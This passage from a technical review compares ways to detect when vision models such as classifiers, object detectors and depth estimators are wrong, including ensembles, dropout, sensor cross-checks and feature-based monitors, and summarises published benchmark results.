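Wrong answers that rank above most of the right ones are a bigger problem, because no threshold can separate them. Other formulas based on the same probabilities can change the order, but only slightly. DOCTOR, one of the scores in the medical study, calculates the risk of error as (1 − g)/g, where g = Σp_k² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give a risk of 0.92, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.27, although both have the same MSP.

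### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

For a *deep ensemble*, developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights. They average the networks' probabilities and treat disagreement as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by running a single network repeatedly.

Comparing predictions from several networks can distinguish two situations that look the same after averaging. If two networks both give "dog" a probability of 0.5, the image may be ambiguous. If one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each network is confident and they disagree. To measure the disagreement, researchers take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The result is 0 bits in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second.

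Using dropout, Jaeger and colleagues found no advantage for disagreement on unfamiliar images, where in theory it should be especially useful because training has not pushed the networks towards a common answer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, disagreement had an AURC of 0.088, compared with 0.081 for average entropy (lower is better).

The main drawback of these methods is the computing resources they need. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) notes that their run time grows in proportion to the number of passes through the network. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 passes per image. If each pass took 20 ms and they ran one after another, they would take a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. Deep ensembles usually need fewer passes, but developers have to train and store every member.

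For object detection, the system also has to match boxes from different runs that belong to the same object. An extra run can reveal a missed object by finding it, whereas the confidence scores of the other boxes cannot. But all the networks learned from the same images, so they may all miss the same unusual pedestrian.

*GroupEnsemble* reduces the computation needed to get several sets of detections from DETR, a detector that searches for objects with a set of learned vectors called queries. It adds more groups of queries and blocks the exchange of information between groups, so that each group produces its own detections in a single pass. But the groups share the backbone's features, so if those features retain no information about a pedestrian, every group will probably miss that person.

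There is little direct evidence on whether internal features or ensembles catch more of object detectors' errors. TRIM and LFA, two of the most recent feature monitors for detectors, do not include an ensemble among their baselines. In the stereo-depth test by Rabiee and Biswas, an ensemble had fewer false alarms than a trained monitor, but that monitor used the camera image, not the depth network's features. For classifiers, the medical study compared ensembles with feature-based scores, and neither was consistently better than MSP.

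### A separate model for the raw image

Some monitors, like ALERT, use only the camera image. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues argued that such a monitor predicts failure better than the vision system's own uncertainty does. They tested their monitor on a small drone flying through a forest.

The drone estimated depth from a single forward-facing camera, then chose among 78 possible flight paths, each 5 m long. For training, the researchers also recorded depth with a stereo camera and treated it as ground truth. The monitor's target was the share of the 78 paths that the drone, using its own depth estimates, correctly classified as safe or leading to a collision. This target required no hand labels and reflected how depth errors affected the flight.

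One half of the monitor processed the current image, and the other half processed *optical flow*, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames. A simple regression model turned their combined features into a failure score. Daftry and colleagues split a dataset of 60,000 summer and winter images into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, keeping continuous sequences together.

The researchers compared the image monitor's score with the average variance that the depth program assigned to its own pixel estimates. They discarded the images that each score rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. The monitor did better with the drone's depth program and with two other depth estimators. For the least accurate estimator, the variance was hardly better than chance.

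The comparison favours the monitor, because it was trained on 50,000 examples of success and failure and the variance was computed without them. A fairer comparison would be with a small model trained on the same targets using the variance map, the depth map and the program's other internal values. The results support training on failures, but they don't show that the image is the best input. ALERT often did worse than the base system's confidence, and Daftry and colleagues expected combining an image-based monitor with the system's own confidence to work best, as it had for ALERT.

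In flight tests at 1.5 m/s, a failure score above 0.5 made the drone stop following its planned path and move sideways, up or down for three seconds. With the monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 m on average, or about 11 minutes, before the pilot had to intervene. That was significantly farther than it flew without the monitor, especially among dense trees.

Some of the improvement may come from the manoeuvre itself. A single camera has to change position to estimate depth, and it doesn't do so during pure rotation, one of this system's known weaknesses. Moving sideways gives the program better views whether or not the alarm was justified. A comparison with the same number of manoeuvres triggered at random times would show how much the monitor contributed.

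### Disagreement between sensors and over time

A vehicle can also check one result against another. Rahman and colleagues' survey describes several ways to do this. A program can project a detected object from the left camera's image onto the right camera's image and check whether the detector found it there too. A tracker can detect that an object has disappeared between frames. LiDAR can locate the edges of the road for comparison with a segmentation network's output. The least demanding method runs the same model on a mirrored image and compares the two outputs. In Yang and colleagues' work on locating parts of objects, the difference between the two outputs correlated strongly with the true error.

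When two results conflict, it is unclear which one is wrong, but a third can help. Suppose a vehicle compares a camera, a LiDAR and a radar in pairs. If the LiDAR and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably at fault. Antonante and colleagues generalised this idea to a graph of consistency tests between sensors, programs and moments in time. The reasoning depends on most of the results being right. If fog affects the camera and the LiDAR in the same way, the radar may wrongly appear faulty.

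Shared failures also limit how many errors the method can catch. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pedestrians, a camera system misses 50 and a LiDAR system misses 100. If the misses were independent, the LiDAR would find 45 of the camera's 50. But distant or half-hidden pedestrians are hard for both systems to detect. If the LiDAR also misses 30 of the camera's 50, comparing the two reveals only 20 camera errors, along with 70 LiDAR errors. Fewer than a quarter of the disagreements would be camera errors.

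Comparing frames has a similar limitation. A tracker can flag when the detector loses a cyclist it found in earlier frames, but it has nothing to track if the detector never found the cyclist.

Checking a detector against a second sensor often takes little computation if the vehicle already has both sensors, and it needs few labels. Yatbaz and colleagues point out in their paper on TRIM that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost in a production vehicle. But a second sensor can detect a pedestrian who left no trace in the first detector's features, which is impossible for a method that reads only those features.

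### Past performance at the same place

Delivery robots and buses travel the same routes repeatedly, so developers can record where their vision systems tend to fail. In work covered by Rahman and colleagues' survey, Gurau and colleagues predicted a pedestrian detector's performance from earlier visits to a location and let the robot drive itself only where the predicted performance was good enough. The same group later also used visual similarity, so that experience from one place could apply to similar-looking places.

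Looking up a location is fast, but collecting the records takes many visits. After ten visits without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 visits without a failure. A fleet could reach that number sooner by sharing records, as long as its vehicles use the same vision system.

The records also become outdated. Yatbaz and colleagues note in their survey that weather and construction work can change how well a system performs at a given place. The method is best suited to lasting causes of error, such as a glass façade or a tunnel exit with strong glare. It cannot warn of a passing hazard, such as a child running into a street where no errors have been recorded.

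### What the classifier benchmarks found

Jaeger and colleagues carried out one of the broadest comparisons for classifiers. Researchers in several fields had been developing scores for catching errors, but each field tested them in its own way. Jaeger and colleagues compared these scores on the same classifiers, using AURC. Their six groups of images included house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered images like those in training, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

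The scores included MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, Mahalanobis distance, ConfidNet and two other methods that learn a confidence score during training. Only ConfidNet and Mahalanobis distance use internal features. The study did not include deep ensembles or monitors that combine several layers.

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. The table shows some of the results for a convolutional classifier, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. "Dropout" is the top probability after averaging 50 dropout passes.

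| Test images | MSP | Dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |

ConfidNet beats plain MSP in four of these seven rows, but its result on wildlife photographs is more than twice as bad as MSP's. The conclusion is therefore about consistency across datasets, and a developer working with tissue slides might reasonably choose ConfidNet. The researchers also count dropout, which takes 50 passes, as a simple softmax baseline. It beats plain MSP in six of the seven rows and is often the best of these baselines.

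Dropout's lead partly reflects better classification. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, so it better separated its classifier's errors from its correct predictions. But the dropout version made fewer errors, which lowered its AURC. Fewer errors benefit users, but they aren't evidence of whether internal features reveal the remaining ones. Developers could also combine the two methods by training a monitor on a classifier that averages dropout passes.

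With a vision transformer as the classifier, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, scoring 21.4 to MSP's 14.2 (lower is better). It did better on images of house numbers, whose digits the classifier had never learned, scoring 124 to MSP's 147. This improvement is consistent with Guérin and colleagues' argument about unknown classes.

In the medical study, Bernhardt and colleagues asked only whether more elaborate scores find errors on images similar to the training data. They tested nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They took more care than most to keep the classifier the same. For example, they trained the networks with dropout even when the score did not use it, so that a better classifier would not be mistaken for a better score. They compared the scores by AUROC and by the share of errors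 missed at a false alarm rate of 20%.

No score consistently beat MSP. This also held with two other network designs, although the researchers left ConfidNet out of that check because of how much computation it needs. Ensembles of three networks classified more accurately on every dataset (66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells), but they were not consistently better at ranking the remaining errors. TrustScore did badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the embedding space and distances were therefore less useful for identifying the correct class.

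Bernhardt and colleagues report that, on most datasets, MSP itself still missed a large share of errors at a false alarm rate of 20%, which is far from good enough. They do not claim to have tested every method, and an ensemble of more than three networks might do better.

Traub and colleagues later raised objections to AURC that make the exact ranking of the methods less certain. Newer methods, such as LogitDynamics and Shin and Kim's CANARY score, add to the softmax output rather than replace it, though their gains are mostly small.

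*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that elaborate reliability scores rarely outperform simple ones. It also cites a medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting. Gogulapati's small CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with these findings, though it included no shifted images.

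### Why detectors may be different

The case for internal features is stronger in object detection, because a detector gives no confidence score to an object it misses, whereas a classifier gives every class a probability. The finding that internal features add little for classifiers is therefore compatible with the finding that detectors need them.

The argument is incomplete because detectors usually produce many candidate boxes and discard those with low scores. A pedestrian whose box scored 0.2 is dropped from the final output but remains in the list of candidates. Yatbaz and colleagues write that a missed object may leave no candidate at all, but how often that happens has to be measured. If most missed objects leave weak candidates, a monitor trained on the full list could catch many of them without using the backbone's features.

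Most published comparisons use much simpler output scores, such as the single confidence value per frame in TRIM. Even simple scores performed nearly as well as internal features in Keser and Knoll's tests on BDD100K and in Rahman and colleagues' per-frame study on KITTI.

The VGGT study and Nakaya and colleagues' work on box errors made fairer comparisons between internal features and the output, and internal features still helped in both. But VGGT is not an object detector, and Nakaya and colleagues scored only boxes the detector had produced, so neither study tests the argument about missed objects.

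A direct test would train the same small network on the unfiltered candidate boxes, on the internal features, and on both, using the same missed-object labels. Researchers could then look separately at missed objects that had no candidate box. If the network could still detect those misses from the internal features, that would support the central claim for internal features.

### Do the features have to be the model's own?

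A monitor could also use features from a network other than the one it monitors, perhaps a much larger one. Rahman and colleagues tested baselines that did this. They nearly matched the detector's own features on KITTI but fell behind on BDD, so even for one detector, how well outside features compare varies by dataset.

*Performance and Failure Cause Estimation for Machine Learning Systems in the Wild*, by Liu, Khan and colleagues, describes PERF, a system for home devices with cameras. It combines a large monitor with features from a small base model. The base model quickly decides whether a person is facing the camera and saves some of its activations. When the device is idle, the monitor uses these activations to estimate whether the decision was right and, if not, whether the cause was blur, poor lighting, something covering the face or a badly placed face crop. Because the monitor runs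 later, PERF can help developers find weaknesses but cannot stop an error as it happens.

The researchers created errors by altering photographs of faces. The base model was right on 80.7% of the altered test images, and the monitor's accuracy was 95.0%. The monitor caught 82.4% of the failures and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the correct answers. These figures depend on artificial causes of error that the monitor was trained on. When it was trained on images with one alteration each, its accuracy at identifying the four causes fell to between 51% and 69% on images with two alterations.

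PERF did worse on CIFAR-10. The base model was right on only 22.1% of the altered images, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have been 77.9% accurate, compared with 75.2% for PERF. The comparison is a little harsh, because Liu and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if it also identifies the causes. Still, PERF raised false alarms on 37% of the base model's correct answers.

Liu and colleagues also changed the monitor's inputs. With an early and a middle layer of the base model, accuracy was 95.0%. Replacing the early layer with the raw image raised it to 95.4%, and using two later layers lowered it to 94.6%. Using early features was therefore no more accurate than using the image, but it does protect privacy because the device doesn't have to store photographs. Every version kept the middle layer and the base model's output, so the test doesn't show how well the image would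 do alone. The test images also came from only two people, so these small differences are uncertain.

An outside model can add knowledge that the base model lacks. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2024) uses large language models and vision-language models to find an image classifier's errors. This could help when a classifier has learned a shortcut, such as recognising ships by the water around them, because the classifier's own features may contain the same shortcut while the outside model may not rely on it. Subramanyam and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on shortcuts, corrupted images and new domains. But if the outside model also classifies these images better, developers might simply use its answers. *DECIDER* would then be most useful where the base model must be kept, for example because it is faster or already certified.

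*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses the model's own image embedding but describes it in human terms. Its method, ORCA, gives CLIP a list of K visual concepts for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel, and ranks the concepts of all classes by how well they match the image. Confidence is high if the top K concepts all belong to one class and low if they come from several.

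One version of ORCA gives higher-ranked concepts more weight. With K = 3, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the top three concepts belong to the classes camel, camel and horse, in that order, ORCA answers "camel" with a confidence of 0.78. If the order is horse, camel, camel, the answer is the same but the confidence drops to 0.56.

The table gives the AUROC for one version of CLIP. The prompt ensemble averages several phrasings of each class name, which takes much less computation than an ensemble of networks.

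| Dataset | Class name, MSP | Prompt ensemble, MSP | Averaged concepts, MSP | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.764 | 0.668 | 0.739 | 0.776 |
| RESISC45 (satellite) | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.782 |

ORCA improves AUROC over plain MSP by at most 0.023, and the prompt ensemble beats ORCA on CIFAR-10 and RESISC45. ORCA looks better at a fixed threshold. On EuroSAT, a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers also accepts 71% of wrong ones with ORCA, compared with 80% with MSP. The methods also give different answers, so their scores are measured on different sets of errors. On EuroSAT, the prompt ensemble raised accuracy from 41% to 49% but lowered AUROC by almost 0.10.

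Concepts can also help explain a mistake. In one example, CLIP classified a ship near a road as a car, and the strongest concepts included "four wheels" and "road vehicle". An engineer could recognise the road as the likely cause, which would be hard to do from a list of activations. Someone has to choose good concepts, though. Nguyen and colleagues selected them by hand for two datasets and, for larger ones, by how well they matched images of each class.

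### The methods side by side

The table counts only the labels needed beyond those used to train the base model. Every method also needs some labelled examples to set a threshold and test it.

| Method | Labels needed | Access to the model | Run-time cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | None | Final output | Almost none | Confident errors and objects with no box |
| Deep ensemble | None | Training code and data, to train more copies | One full pass per network | Errors that all the networks share |
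| Monte Carlo dropout | None | A network with dropout layers | Usually 10 to 50 passes | Errors that stay the same whichever units are off |
| Separate image model | A record of the base model's errors | Outputs, during training only | One extra network, which can run first | Errors on images that look easy |
| Disagreement between sensors or over time | None | Outputs | Little computation, but possibly extra sensors | Failures that affect every source, and objects never detected |
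| Past performance at the same place | Results from many visits | Outputs | Storage and a quick lookup | New places, changed conditions and brief events |
| Internal-feature monitor | A record of the base model's errors | Activations, during training and use | Often a small network, under 1 ms for LFA | Objects that leave no trace in the features, and unfamiliar kinds of error |
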